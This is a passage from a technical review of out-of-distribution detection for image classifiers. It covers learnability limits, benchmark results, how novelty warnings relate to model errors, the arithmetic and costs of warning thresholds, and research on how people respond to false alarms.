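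They proved that no method can do this if every combination is allowed. The reason is easiest to see when familiar and unfamiliar inputs overlap. Suppose familiar inputs are numbers spread evenly between 0 and 1, and half of all inputs are unfamiliar. In one hospital, the unfamiliar inputs lie between 2 and 3, so the best detector flags everything above 1 and makes no errors. In another, they lie between 0.9 and 1, where they outnumber the familiar inputs ten to one. The best detector there flags everything above 0.9, including the familiar inputs in that range, so it wrongly flags 5% of all inputs.

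Both hospitals have the same familiar data, so any training method produces the same detector for both. If it flags only numbers above 1, it misses every unfamiliar input in the second hospital and is wrong half the time. If it flags numbers above 0.9, it has a needless 5% error rate in the first. Adding more familiar data can't help, because the data contain no information about which hospital the detector is in.

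The paper also covers the case where familiar and unfamiliar inputs never overlap. Detection can still be unlearnable if there are infinitely many possible inputs and the family of detectors has limited flexibility, as with networks of a fixed size. With finitely many possible inputs and a flexible enough family, detection is learnable. The number of possible digital images is finite, but so large that this guarantee is of little practical use.

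Far-OOD inputs are a more useful exception. If there is always some minimum gap between familiar and unfamiliar inputs, detection is learnable under fairly mild conditions, and even a method based on the nearest training examples will work with enough data. Near-OOD inputs may have no such gap. A fifteen-year-old's X-ray can look just like a young adult's, and no detector that sees only the image can reliably separate the two. Fang and colleagues left a full theory of near-OOD detection as an open question.

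The theorem rules out a guarantee across all combinations, but a developer needs a detector for only some of them. A detector may still do well on a particular near-OOD test, as DINOv3 does on CIFAR-10 against CIFAR-100. The developer still has to know something about which differences matter, and the familiar data can't supply that knowledge.

### Gains from pre-training

Much of that knowledge now comes from pre-training, in which a network first learns from a large, varied collection of data. *Exploring the Limits of Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Fort, Ren and Lakshminarayanan, 2021) showed how much this could help. With CIFAR-100 as the familiar data and CIFAR-10 as the unfamiliar data, vision transformers pre-trained on ImageNet-21K raised the AUROC from about 0.85, the previous best, to more than 0.96. It rose to 0.987 with one labeled example of each unfamiliar class, and to 0.995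 with ten. On a test with bacterial DNA sequences, where the pre-training used no labels, the AUROC reached only 0.77, up from 0.66.

ImageNet-21K contains animals and vehicles like those in CIFAR-10, so the network had been pre-trained on similar classes even though the final classifier had not been trained on them. Pre-training might therefore help only with classes that appear in the pre-training data. Bitterwolf and colleagues tested this and found no substantial difference in how much pre-training helped between NINCO classes that overlap with ImageNet-21K and those that don't. That is some evidence that the features themselves are better, although it seems at odds with the jump that Li, Lu and colleagues saw on ImageNet-OOD.

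The kind of pre-training also matters. Among the networks that Bitterwolf and colleagues tested, several pre-trained on image captions or on a private Google collection of 300 million images were among the most accurate classifiers but were surprisingly poor at detecting out-of-distribution inputs. Networks trained only on ImageNet all detected them about equally well when each used its best detection method, regardless of how accurately they classified images.

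### Objects in a larger scene

The pattern changes when a model has to find objects as well as label them, as in a self-driving car. An object detector draws a box around each object it finds and labels it. Only these boxes can get a novelty score, so an unknown object can't be flagged if the detector draws no box around it.

*FindMeIfYouCan* (Montoya, Gomez-Villa and colleagues, 2025) is a benchmark that counts such omissions. For models trained on the 20 classes of Pascal VOC, a collection of everyday photos, the near-OOD objects include foxes, bears and zebras, which resemble the known dogs, cats and horses. A third group, "farther", consists of everyday objects shown to models trained on driving scenes. The models often drew a box around near-OOD objects, and the novelty scores correctly identified about 14% of all near-OOD objects as unknown. In the farther group, the share was between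 3% and 9%, depending on the type of score. The models found near-OOD objects more easily but more often mistook them for a known class, so a bear might be labelled "dog". They usually drew no box around less familiar objects.

AUROC and FPR95 don't account for objects a model misses, because researchers compute them only from the boxes it draws. In the benchmark that most earlier work used, one model drew no boxes in 59% of the images from one unfamiliar dataset, and those images had no effect on its score. The benchmark's unfamiliar images also included familiar objects, such as people and dining tables, but every box in them counted as a mistake. Montoya and colleagues removed the images with familiar objects by hand.

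The comparison between groups isn't entirely fair, because the models trained on driving scenes were also worse at finding the objects they had trained on. Some of the drop in the farther group may come from weaker models rather than stranger objects. Lowering the confidence threshold for a box would also let the models find more unknown objects, but they would draw more boxes around nothing.

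## Does an unfamiliar input mean a wrong output?

Even a detector that recognised every unfamiliar input would help users only if the model tended to get those inputs wrong. Researchers can test this without building such a detector, because in an experiment they already know which inputs came from a different source. They can flag exactly those inputs and count how many of the model's errors are among them.

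### The four combinations

Guérin and colleagues describe the problem with two sets of inputs. If $f(x)$ is the model's output and $\Omega(x)$ is the right answer, the model's scope is

$$\mathcal{D}_f = \{x : f(x) = \Omega(x)\},$$

which contains every input the model gets right. The other set, $\mathcal{D}_{\text{ID}}$, contains the familiar inputs. A novelty warning works as an error warning only to the extent that the two sets match. The familiar set depends on the training data alone, while the scope depends on the model, and two models trained on the same data will usually have different scopes.

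An input can be unfamiliar, lead to a wrong output, both, or neither. The table gives examples for a chest X-ray program trained on adults and shows what would happen if a perfect novelty detector controlled the warnings.

| | The program is right | The program is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Familiar input | It finds nothing on a healthy adult's X-ray. No warning appears, and none is needed. | It overlooks a small tumour on an adult's X-ray. This is a missed error. |
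| Unfamiliar input | It finds nothing on a healthy ten-year-old's X-ray. The warning is needless. | It reports a toddler's thymus as an enlarged heart. The warning is useful. |

Guérin and colleagues found that a classifier can be wrong about a familiar input and right about an unfamiliar one. Theirs mislabelled an unaltered CIFAR-10 photo of a frog, but still recognised a cat in a photo that had been extremely brightened. Under semantic shift, the input belongs to none of the classes the classifier was trained on, so any label it gives is wrong.

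Both mismatches also occur in medical imaging. *Comparative Benchmarking of Failure Detection Methods in Medical Image Segmentation* (2024) tested networks that outline organs or tumours on scans. The networks usually did better on familiar scans, but they outlined some scans from a different source well and failed on some familiar ones, especially in the COVID and kidney tumour datasets. The kidney tumour dataset contained no unfamiliar scans, so even a perfect novelty detector would have flagged none of the failures there.

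The harm from a shift can also depend on which property of the scan changes. In one task in *CURE-OOD* (2026), a benchmark for models that predict patients' survival from scans, three changes in how the scans were made each lowered the model's performance score by 0.040 to 0.061, while a change in slice thickness lowered it by only 0.001. A warning about unusual slice thickness would describe the scan accurately but make doctors doubt predictions that were about as good as usual.

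### Errors that a perfect detector misses

To measure the mismatch, Guérin and colleagues used CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and SVHN in turn as the familiar data and paired each with nine unfamiliar datasets. Three contained new classes, three contained test images that had been brightened, blurred or pixelated (covariate shifts), and three contained adversarial images, which an attacker alters slightly to make a network fail. The researchers tested each of the 27 pairings on two network designs, ResNet and DenseNet, for a total of 54 test settings.

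The researchers then simulated a detector that flags every unfamiliar image and no familiar one. They measured its recall (the share of the network's errors that it flags) and its precision (the share of flagged outputs that are wrong).

With new classes, the ideal detector's precision was always 1, because a network can't correctly label a class it wasn't trained on. But its median recall over the 18 new-class settings was below 0.93, so it missed more than 7% of the errors in at least half of them. Every error it missed was on a familiar image. Recall was lower for covariate shift and adversarial images, and precision also dropped considerably, because the networks labelled many of the altered images correctly.

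These recall figures depend on how many unfamiliar inputs the test contains. Let $\pi$ be the share of unfamiliar inputs, $e_u$ the model's error rate on them, and $e_f$ its error rate on familiar inputs. The recall of a perfect novelty detector is then

$$\text{recall} = \frac{\pi e_u}{\pi e_u + (1-\pi)e_f}.$$

The CIFAR-10 classifier in the brightness example got 93.7% of familiar images right, so $e_f$ is 0.063. With new classes, $e_u$ is 1.

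| Share of inputs from new classes | Share of errors that a perfect detector flags |
|---|---|
| 50% | 94% |
| 10% | 64% |
| 1% | 14% |

The altered datasets are copies of the test images, so about half of the images in those tests were presumably unfamiliar. Few deployed systems would receive such a high share. If one in a hundred X-rays sent to a hospital's program were unfamiliar, and the error rates were the same, a perfect novelty detector would give no warning for 86% of the program's errors. The median of 0.93 is therefore better read as a favourable case than as an estimate of what users would get.

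The formula also explains why recall is lower under covariate shift. Brightening images by a factor of 3, as in these experiments, raises the CIFAR-10 classifier's error rate to 0.448. With equal numbers of familiar and unfamiliar images, recall would be 88%, because the classifier now makes fewer errors on unfamiliar images and as many as before on familiar ones.

### Why the best novelty detector may not find the most errors

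A detector that wrongly flags a familiar photo as unfamiliar still helps the user if the model mislabelled the photo. A novelty test counts that flag as a mistake, so a detector can score worse on the test because it catches the model's errors.

Guérin and colleagues compared six detectors in all 54 settings on how well they identified unfamiliar images and, separately, on how well they identified errors. Four used the logits: MSP, the energy score, and versions of both with ReAct, a method that clips unusually high values in the network's last layer. The other two were the Mahalanobis score and Outside-the-Box, which draws boxes around the features of the training images and flags anything outside them. The two comparisons gave different rankings. Outside-the-Box clearly caught the largest share of errors, but it did not stand out in the same way at finding unfamiliar images. The researchers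 set most thresholds using the correct answers, which a deployed system doesn't have, so the experiment compares the detectors at their best.

The results of Krumpl and colleagues for MSP, KNN and GRAM can be used to work out how a ranking reverses. They reported three AUROCs for each detector: unfamiliar against correctly classified images ($A_{uc}$), unfamiliar against misclassified images ($A_{um}$), and misclassified against correctly classified images ($A_{mc}$). Suppose that a network gets a share $a$ of familiar images right, and that a test contains $n$ images from new classes and $m$ misclassified familiar images. Then

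$$\text{AUROC}_{\text{novelty}} = a A_{uc} + (1-a) A_{um}, \qquad \text{AUROC}_{\text{errors}} = \frac{n A_{uc} + m A_{mc}}{n+m}.$$

A classifier with 76% accuracy, about that of an ordinary ResNet-50, misclassifies 24 of 100 familiar images. The table gives the results of adding 100 unfamiliar images to these 100, and of adding only one.

| Detector | Finding unfamiliar images | Finding errors, 100 unfamiliar images | Finding errors, 1 unfamiliar image |
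|---|---|---|---|
| MSP | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.85 |
| KNN | 0.88 | 0.84 | 0.64 |
| GRAM | 0.90 | 0.82 | 0.52 |

GRAM is the best of the three at finding unfamiliar images and the worst at finding errors. When unfamiliar images are scarce, it is hardly better than guessing at finding errors. The figures are only illustrative, since they combine averages over 56 networks with a single accuracy value, but the reversal in GRAM's ranking doesn't depend on the exact numbers.

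*ImageNet-OOD* (Yang, Zhang and Russakovsky, 2023) observed the same effect directly. It tested nine scores on 13 networks trained on ImageNet, using a new hand-cleaned dataset of classes outside the training set as the unfamiliar images. The maximum logit was slightly better than MSP at finding new classes (AUROC 0.805 against 0.798) but worse at finding errors of any kind (0.841 against 0.869).

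This is puzzling, because every image from a new class counts as an error in the second test too. The researchers compared how the two scores ranked each group of images and found that they ranked the new classes almost identically. The maximum logit had gained its advantage by rating misclassified ImageNet photos as more familiar than MSP did. Because those photos are familiar, this improves the result on a novelty test, but a user who relied on the score would get fewer warnings about wrong labels.

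Many of these scores also react to changes that leave the output correct. In one example, the network correctly labeled a photo of an ostrich with close to 100% confidence. After the researchers zoomed in, the label was still correct and the confidence was 98%. By MSP, the photo still ranked as more familiar than 95% of the images from new classes. By ViM, which combines features with logits, that share fell from over 99% to 62%, so ViM would be much more likely to trigger a needless warning.

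Even when networks were untrained, their scores tended to mark blurred images as unfamiliar and noisy ones as familiar. A network with random weights has not learned from any images, so none should count as more familiar than another, and a sound detector should do no better or worse than guessing. Detectors apparently respond in part to how an image looks, regardless of what the network has learned from.

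### Confidence against specialised scores

The most thorough comparison is FD-Shifts, a benchmark from *A Call to Reflect on Evaluation Practices for Failure Detection in Image Classification*. In that paper, Jaeger, Lüth and colleagues (2022) argued that several fields were working on the same problem without comparing their methods. Researchers in one field tested whether a score finds misclassified familiar images, while those in OOD detection tested whether it finds new classes. Both groups justified their work by the need to catch a classifier's errors.

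FD-Shifts tests all of these scores on errors from several sources. A hypothetical classifier of apes and bears illustrates them:

- Familiar images include new photos of the kinds of ape and bear in the training data.
- Corruptions include blur, noise and similar damage. The benchmark uses 15 types at five intensities.
- Sub-class shifts are covariate shifts in which the class is known but the variety is not, such as an ape of a kind missing from the training data.
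- New classes can be near the training data, like a meerkat, or far from it, like a house number.

The benchmark grades each score by the area under the risk-coverage curve (AURC). To compute it, researchers sort the outputs from most to least confident, find the error rate for the top output, the top two, and so on, and average these rates. Suppose one of a classifier's four outputs is wrong. If the wrong one ranks third, the error rates are 0, 0, 1/3 and 1/4, and the AURC is 0.146. If it ranks last, the AURC is 0.063. A lower AURC is better. A more accurate classifier also lowers it, so a method can't gain by making the classifier worse and then catching the extra errors.

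The table gives AURC values, multiplied by 1,000, for a vision transformer trained on CIFAR-100. Only values in the same row are comparable, because the test sets differ in how many errors are unavoidable.

| Test images | MSP | Maximum logit | Mahalanobis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar | 14.2 | 23.5 | 21.4 |
| Corrupted | 69.0 | 79.0 | 83.4 |
| Unseen sub-classes | 70.0 | 86.1 | 158 |
| New classes (CIFAR-10) | 238 | 226 | 219 |
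| New classes (house numbers) | 456 | 452 | 470 |

When the right answer was among the classifier's labels, MSP had the lowest value. With few exceptions, either MSP or a variant that averages 50 runs of the network with random parts switched off had the lowest value in such cases across the benchmark's six training datasets and two classifier types. No specialised method did better than these baselines across the range of failure sources.

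Jaeger and colleagues conclude that OOD scores have an advantage only when the new classes are far-OOD, not near-OOD. The CIFAR-10 row is slightly more favorable to those scores than this conclusion suggests. But on wildlife photos with new classes, the Mahalanobis score did much worse than MSP (360 against 267), so its advantage on near-OOD inputs is at best unreliable.

The benchmark's test on new classes favours the OOD scores because the researchers removed the familiar images that the classifier had got wrong. They did this to measure only how well a score handles new classes, which is sensible for studying one source of failure at a time. But a user would meet errors on new classes and familiar images together, and MSP is better at catching the latter.

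Earlier papers may also have understated how good the softmax baseline is. Large classifiers are often so confident that, at the usual 32-bit precision, many top probabilities round to exactly 1, and those outputs can't be ranked against each other. For the transformer trained on CIFAR-10, computing the softmax at 64 bits raised MSP's AUROC for finding errors from 0.859 to 0.949. Comparing a new detector with MSP can therefore be unfair to MSP unless this rounding has been ruled out.

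### Later evidence

Studies since then have mostly found the same thing. *When Does Perturbation Consistency Add Information Beyond Softmax Confidence?* (October 2026) cites careful evaluations in which elaborate scores rarely did better than simple ones based on the softmax or the logits. It also mentions a benchmark on medical images under distribution shift in which no score, including the softmax baseline, was best in every setting.

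The pattern extends to video. *Adaptive Confidence Regularization for Multimodal Failure Detection* (Liu, Dong and colleagues, 2026) tested classifiers that identify human actions from video and the motion between frames. The table gives the AUROC for separating wrong outputs from right ones.

| Dataset | MSP | Maximum logit | Energy |
|---|---|---|---|
| HMDB51 | 0.883 | 0.857 | 0.850 |
| HAC | 0.893 | 0.851 | 0.848 |
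| Kinetics-600 | 0.873 | 0.813 | 0.801 |
| EPIC-Kitchens | 0.765 | 0.769 | 0.767 |

MSP has a clearly higher AUROC on three datasets and is level on the fourth. The main tests contain only known classes, which suits MSP. The ranking can also change at a fixed threshold. On HAC, with the threshold set to pass 95% of correct outputs, 59% of wrong outputs passed with the energy score and 67% with MSP. A warning system has to use one threshold, so a developer can't choose its score by AUROC alone.

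Training a classifier to detect unfamiliar inputs doesn't necessarily help find its errors. Liu and colleagues cite evidence that one such method, outlier exposure, is ineffective for finding errors. They explain that it compresses the range of confidence on familiar inputs, which makes right and wrong outputs harder to tell apart. Li, Lu and colleagues also measured a loss of accuracy under covariate shift with the same method.

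In *From Misclassifications to Outliers*, Li, Sha and colleagues (2026) evaluated both tasks together. They found that OOD-based methods brought notable gains on far-OOD inputs but only marginal ones on near-OOD inputs. These findings match the FD-Shifts results fairly well, although the researchers designed their own measures. They propose judging reliability with two scores at once.

*Perturbation-Based Epistemic Uncertainty for Failure Detection in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) studied failure detection outside classification, in models that turn camera images and written instructions into robot movements. Some detectors measured how far a model's internal representations had moved from familiar ones, and their performance varied widely across 12 groups of tasks. According to the paper, this is probably because successful attempts can also produce unfamiliar representations. For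 example, a robot may reach around an unfamiliar obstacle and still pick up a cup.

MSP is worse at finding errors under shift. When Yang, Zhang and Russakovsky combined their new classes with ImageNet-R, which shows known classes in unusual styles, MSP's AUROC for errors was 0.761, down from 0.869 with ordinary ImageNet photos, though it was still the best of the nine scores. *TrustLoRA* (2025) also reports that covariate shift makes a classifier's wrong outputs much harder to separate from its right ones.

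### The case for novelty

Semantic shift is the best argument for novelty warnings. If a detector correctly identifies an input as belonging to an unknown class, the model's output is wrong, however confident the model is. Confidence can be a very poor guide to these errors. For example, the network trained on cars and trucks labelled dogs as trucks with its usual confidence.

But the flag has to be correct and has to be about the class. A detector's score doesn't separate an airplane from an odd photo of a cat, and in tests by Yang, Zhang and Russakovsky, most scores indicated more novelty for familiar classes in unusual styles than for new classes. With ImageNet-R as the familiar side and new classes as the unfamiliar side, all nine scores had an AUROC below 0.5. Such a flag leaves the user unsure whether the model has no right answer available or the input is just a drawing of a familiar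 class.

Another argument for novelty detectors is that they need only familiar data, so developers don't have to foresee the failures. A developer could instead train a second network to predict the first one's errors, but that requires examples of errors, which are scarce. The ResNet-34 that Guérin and colleagues used misclassified only 127 of its 50,000 training images. Failures on unfamiliar inputs are even harder to collect because, as *The Best of Both Worlds* (2024) notes, it is difficult to foresee which new classes a model will encounter.

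FD-Shifts offers some support for this. ConfidNet, an addition to a classifier that learns to predict the probability of the true class, did well on some datasets but had a worse AURC than MSP on familiar wildlife photos (143 against 62). So a learned error predictor can do worse than a simple score even without any shift. But MSP doesn't need examples of errors either, so the argument favours novelty over trained error predictors without settling whether novelty is better than MSP.

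Developers can also use known errors when fitting a novelty detector. Most detectors learn what is normal from all the training data, including images the classifier gets wrong. Guérin and colleagues removed those images before fitting a simple version of Outside-the-Box, which shrank its boxes. Its average recall of errors rose from 0.75 to 0.77, while its precision stayed at about 0.68. The gain is small but consistent across the 54 settings, and it takes almost no extra work.

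Developers can measure a program's error rate on familiar inputs by testing it on held-out data, and a hospital can weigh that rate before buying the program. The rate does not carry over to unfamiliar inputs, where accuracy might be almost as high or close to zero. A novelty flag could therefore be worth showing even when the output is probably right, to tell users that the published accuracy may not apply. This is a weaker message than "this output may be wrong", so it would need different wording.

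Some covariate shifts remove the information needed for a right answer. *The Invisible Gorilla Effect in Out-of-distribution Detection* (2026) argues that a model should not be expected to cope with every change that leaves the possible labels intact. If an X-ray is so overexposed that the lungs are invisible, the possible findings are the same as before, but no model could choose between them reliably. The paper recommends flagging such inputs and discarding the predictions. An error detector should flag them too, but only a novelty detector would do so because of the image itself.

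### Defining OOD by the model's errors

Some researchers, including Zhang and colleagues, want the classifier to handle covariate shift, while others want the detector to reject every shifted image. *Unexplored Faces of Robustness and Out-of-Distribution* (2024) criticises both policies as too coarse because they treat every image in a dataset the same way.

Averly and Chao (2023), in *Unified Out-Of-Distribution Detection*, propose that the answer should depend on the model. For a classifier $f$ and an input $x$ with true label $y$, they define the correct decision as

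$$z = \begin{cases} \text{accept}, & f(x) = y \\ \text{reject}, & f(x) \ne y. \end{cases}$$

The "reject" group includes all inputs from new classes and any familiar or shifted inputs that the classifier gets wrong. Both older policies are special cases. Rejecting every shifted input and accepting every familiar one would be right if the classifier were always correct on familiar inputs and always wrong on shifted ones. Accepting every shifted input would be right if the classifier never made mistakes on known classes.

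Real classifiers are in between, and they differ widely. The table gives the percentage of images that three of them classified correctly. CLIP appears in a small and a large version.

| Shifted images | ResNet-50 | CLIP (ResNet-50) | CLIP (ViT-L/14) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNetV2 (newer photos) | 72.4 | 59.5 | 75.8 |
| Sketches | 24.1 | 35.5 | 59.6 |
| ImageNet-R (unusual styles) | 36.2 | 60.6 | 87.7 |
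| ImageNet-A (chosen to be hard) | 0.0 | 22.8 | 70.7 |

An ideal warning system would flag 64% of the ImageNet-R images for the ordinary ResNet-50 but only 12% of the same images for the large CLIP model. A detector that judged only whether the images looked unusual would give both sets of users the same warnings. MSP, with a threshold that passes 95% of familiar images, flagged 28% for ResNet-50 and 4% for CLIP. Both shares are too low, but MSP correctly flagged more images for ResNet-50.

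Averly and Chao tested five scores under this definition. MSP was the best at finding misclassified familiar images with every classifier they used, and generally the best at separating right from wrong outputs on shifted images. No score was consistently best on new classes. More accurate classifiers generally made errors easier to find, which suggests that improving the model often improves the warnings too. Exceptions included a ResNet-50 whose errors were harder to detect even though modern training methods had made it more accurate.

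The definition also changes how to set a threshold. Developers usually choose one that passes 95% of familiar inputs, including those the model gets wrong. The threshold can be stricter if it only has to pass 95% of the familiar inputs the model gets right. With the stricter threshold, every score caught more inputs from new classes, and MSP improved the most, roughly matching the newer methods. Most of the additional familiar images flagged were ones the classifier had mislabelled.

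The proposal settles how to grade a detector, but it has problems as a definition of "out-of-distribution" (OOD). An ordinary photo from the training source becomes OOD if the model mislabels it, so a warning that the input is unlike the training data would be false. Applying the definition also requires knowing the right answer, which nobody does when a user submits an input. Finally, the definition counts lucky guesses as acceptable. If a classifier guesses between "cat" and "dog" on images too washed out to interpret, it will be right about half the time, and under this definition a detector should let those correct guesses pass without a warning.

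## How often would a novelty warning point to a real error?

A real novelty detector misses some unfamiliar inputs and flags some familiar ones. The chance that its warning points to an error depends on how common unfamiliar inputs are, how often the model gets each kind of input wrong, and how often the detector flags each kind.

### The arithmetic of a flag

Let $\pi$ again be the share of unfamiliar inputs, and $e_f$ and $e_u$ the model's error rates on familiar and unfamiliar ones. The detector flags a share $r_f$ of the familiar inputs and $r_u$ of the unfamiliar ones. Multiplying each group's flags by its error rate gives the flagged errors, and dividing those by all the flags gives the chance that a flagged output is wrong:

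$$P(\text{error}\mid\text{flag}) = \frac{(1-\pi)\,r_f e_f + \pi\, r_u e_u}{(1-\pi)\,r_f + \pi\, r_u}.$$

The same steps give the chance of an error when there is no flag:

$$P(\text{error}\mid\text{no flag}) = \frac{(1-\pi)(1-r_f)\,e_f + \pi(1-r_u)\,e_u}{(1-\pi)(1-r_f) + \pi(1-r_u)}.$$

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a hospital's program reads 10,000 chest X-rays, 9,500 from adults, which are familiar to it, and 500 from children, which are not. It misreads 10% of the adults' X-rays and 40% of the children's, for a total of 950 + 200 = 1,150 errors. A novelty detector flags 5% of the adults' X-rays, or 475, of which about 48 were misread. It also flags 30% of the children's, or 150, of which 60 were misread. Doctors see 625 warnings, and about 108 of them (17%) point to a real error.

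| Detector | Warnings | Warnings on wrong outputs | Share of all errors caught | Error rate without a warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flags 30% of unfamiliar inputs | 625 | 17% | 9% | 11.1% |
| Flags 82% of unfamiliar inputs | 885 | 24% | 18% | 10.3% |
| Perfect | 500 | 40% | 17% | 10.0% |

The rates of 30% and 82% are about what InterNeg achieved on SSB-hard and textures, respectively. The detector with the 82% rate catches slightly more errors than the perfect one, but only because some of its 475 mistaken flags on adults' X-rays happen to fall on errors.

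The chance of an error given a flag is a weighted average of $e_f$ and $e_u$, so in this example no detector can raise it above 40%. If the unfamiliar inputs all belonged to new classes, the program would get every one wrong, and the chance would be higher. Even then, only 32% of the first detector's warnings would point to an error, because three quarters of them would still be about adults. With the original error rates, if only 1% of the X-rays were children's, 11.7% of its warnings would point to an error. The program's overall error rate would be 10.3%, so a doctor would learn almost nothing from a warning.

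### When flags and errors go together

These figures assume that, within each group, the detector flags wrong outputs as often as right ones. That is roughly true of GRAM on familiar images, where its scores were no better than chance at finding errors. It isn't true of confidence-based scores. *Learning Confidence for Out-of-Distribution Detection in Neural Networks* (2018) reports that misclassified familiar images behaved so much like unfamiliar ones that developers could use them as a substitute when setting a threshold.

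Suppose that 190 of the 475 flagged adults' X-rays have wrong outputs, instead of 48. Then 250 of the 625 warnings, or 40%, point to an error, and the detector catches 22% of all errors. It matches the perfect novelty detector on the first measure and beats it on the second, although it still misses 70% of the children's X-rays. All of the improvement comes from catching more errors on familiar inputs.

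The assumption can also fail in the other direction. A detector might flag children's X-rays mainly for a harmless difference, such as the way a particular machine crops the image. If the program is wrong about only 20% of the children's X-rays that the detector flags, 12.4% of the warnings point to an error, barely above the overall error rate of 11.5%.

### What a warning has to save

A lower threshold catches more errors but adds needless warnings. The table shows how many, assuming normally distributed scores as before. With a separation of $d = 1.12$, a threshold that flags 5% of familiar inputs flags 30% of unfamiliar ones, as in the example.

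| Familiar flagged | Unfamiliar flagged | Needless warnings | Errors caught | Missed errors | Warnings on wrong outputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 11% | 120 | 32 | 1,118 | 21% |
| 5% | 30% | 517 | 108 | 1,042 | 17% |
| 20% | 61% | 1,893 | 312 | 838 | 14% |

Whether a lower threshold is worthwhile depends on costs. Let $C$ be the average cost of a needless warning, including the doctor's time and any correct outputs she discards. Let $B$ be the average benefit of a warning about a wrong output, after subtracting her time and allowing for the warnings she ignores. If a share $p$ of warnings are on wrong outputs, warning pays when

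$$pB > (1-p)C, \qquad\text{or}\qquad p > \frac{C}{B+C}.$$

For the warnings to do more good than harm, $B$ has to be more than 4.8 times $C$ at the middle threshold and more than 6.1 times $C$ at the lowest. If $B$ is exactly 6 times $C$, the middle threshold is the best of the three, with a net gain of about $128C$. The highest threshold gives a net gain of about $74C$, and the lowest gives a net loss of about $21C$.

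At the middle threshold, 11.1% of outputs without a warning are still wrong, so if $B$ is more than 8 times $C$, a doctor should check every output and the detector is unnecessary. The warning therefore changes what a doctor should do only when $B$ is between 4.8 and 8 times $C$. For a perfect detector, the range is wider, from 1.5 to 9 times $C$.

This assumes that the doctor has time to check everything. If she can check only 625 outputs, she would find about 72 errors by choosing at random and 108 by following the warnings. A weak detector can therefore help a user choose what to check, even where checking everything would be better.

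### Why a threshold may not hold in use

A developer can measure $r_f$ before release by running the detector on familiar inputs held back from training. *The Signal in the Noise* (2026) proves that familiar data are enough to control this rate for the detector it introduces. But to weigh needless flags against missed inputs, a developer also needs $r_u$, which they can't measure from familiar data alone.

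Tests can make unfamiliar inputs look easier to detect than they are. *Beyond AUROC & co. for evaluating out-of-distribution detection performance* (2023) criticises the practice of setting a different threshold for each unfamiliar dataset, because a deployed system has to use one threshold for everything. A hospital can't use one threshold for children's X-rays and another for knee X-rays unless it already knows which kind it has received.

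One solution, proposed in *Learning Confidence*, is to set the threshold using misclassified familiar images instead of unfamiliar ones. In every test in that paper, this gave a stricter threshold than the best one for unfamiliar images, so a developer who used it would get more needless flags but fewer misses. Another solution is to adjust the threshold after release. *Taming False Positives in Out-of-Distribution Detection with Human Feedback* (2024) notes that the share of unfamiliar inputs that pass as familiar can fluctuate widely as their source changes, even if the familiar inputs stay the same. It proposes having experts label some of the incoming inputs and using the labels to keep that share below a chosen limit. The labeling takes expert time, which the warnings were supposed to save.

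The share of familiar inputs that a detector flags can also change with the mix of classes. Suppose a detector flags 2% of cat photos and 8% of dog photos. It flags 5% overall if the two are equally common, but 7.4% if nine in ten photos are of dogs. *Class-wise Thresholding for Robust Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2021) simulated such changes for a CIFAR-10 classifier, using a threshold meant to flag about 5% of familiar images. The actual rate varied more widely as the mix of classes moved further from the original.

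A low false alarm rate can still produce many warnings if the system makes decisions often. *Evidence of Absence* (2026) describes a system that uses sound to warn drivers of hidden hazards. When false alarms were limited to 1%, 2% and 5% of time windows, the system produced 58, 107 and 262 false alarms per hour of hazard-free driving. The recordings contained only about six minutes of such driving, so the figure of 58 is based on six alarms, but even a much lower rate would be hard to tolerate.

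### Crying wolf

A doctor who reads 50 X-rays a day would see about three of the example's 625 warnings each day, and one every two days would point to an error. Research on alarms suggests that after many false ones, people tend to respond slowly or ignore them, which is called the "cry wolf" effect. Researchers call the share of alarms that are correct the positive predictive value (PPV). In the example, it is 17%.

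*Decision-making and response strategies in interaction with alarms* (Manzey, Gérard and Wiczorek, 2014) reports four experiments with 256 participants in a simulated chemical plant. An alarm system inspected containers, and participants decided whether to send each one for rework while also doing mental arithmetic. The system always caught 80% of faulty containers and wrongly flagged 40% of good ones. The researchers varied the PPV (the share of alarms that were correct) from 0.1 to 0.9 by changing only how many containers were faulty. They told participants the actual rates, and the payment scheme penalised misses and false alarms equally.

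In the first experiment, participants had no way to check an alarm. By the second half, they acted on about 16% of alarms when the PPV was 0.1, and on almost all of them when it was 0.7 or 0.9. Of the 35 people with a PPV of 0.5 or less, 16 ignored at least 90% of alarms, 16 acted on some of them, and three acted on nearly all. Ignoring alarms maximises correct decisions when most are false and nobody can check them, but it is dangerous if a miss does much more harm than a false alarm.

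The effect almost disappeared in the second experiment, where participants could check each alarm against reliable data. Checking took about eight seconds, during which they couldn't do the arithmetic. Even with a PPV of 0.1, they checked most alarms, and nobody ignored 90% of them. They made the right decision on 98% of alarms at that PPV, compared with 82% at a PPV of 0.7, where they more often acted without checking. Lengthening the check to about 14 seconds changed little. But when the researchers added a third task, participants with a PPV of 0.1 ignored most alarms again, and three of the 12 ignored over 90%.

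This is encouraging for novelty warnings if users have time to check. But the plant's data settled the question in seconds, while a doctor may have to reread the whole X-ray and could still be unsure. She can easily confirm that the patient is a child, but that shows only that the detector was right about novelty.

*Navigating Imperfect Automation* (Schuler, 2024) pooled results from 22 studies in which people responded to alarms while doing at least one other task. For each 10-point rise in the percentage of alarms that were correct (PPV), the share of alarms that people followed without checking rose by about 7 points, and the share they checked fell by about 5. The estimate for checking comes from only three studies.

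Schuler also sets out when checking is worthwhile, using a condition from Yang. If a check costs $c$ and always reveals the truth, and a right decision is worth $v$ more than a wrong one, a person should check when

$$\frac{c}{v} < \text{PPV} < 1 - \frac{c}{v}.$$

The user should ignore the alarm below this range and follow it above. With a positive predictive value (PPV) of 0.17, checking is worthwhile only if its burden is less than 17% of the value of a right decision.

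He tested people's behaviour with 125 students who steered a drone display while an unreliable aid reported possible threats. Students lost an average of 3.97 points in the steering task when they checked an alarm, and a correct decision earned at most 5, so by this condition nobody should have checked. Yet in the last quarter of the experiment, 45 students still checked at least 90% of alarms. The estimated loss may be wrong, because participants chose when to check, but the result suggests that some people will keep checking a poor warning even when their other work suffers.

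### How reliable does an aid have to be?

A common rule of thumb, from Wickens and Dixon (2007), is that an aid should be right at least 70% of the time. They combined 35 results from earlier experiments that compared people using imperfect aids with people who had none. Below about 70% reliability, people did worse with the aid than without it. Reliability explained only 41% of the variation in performance.

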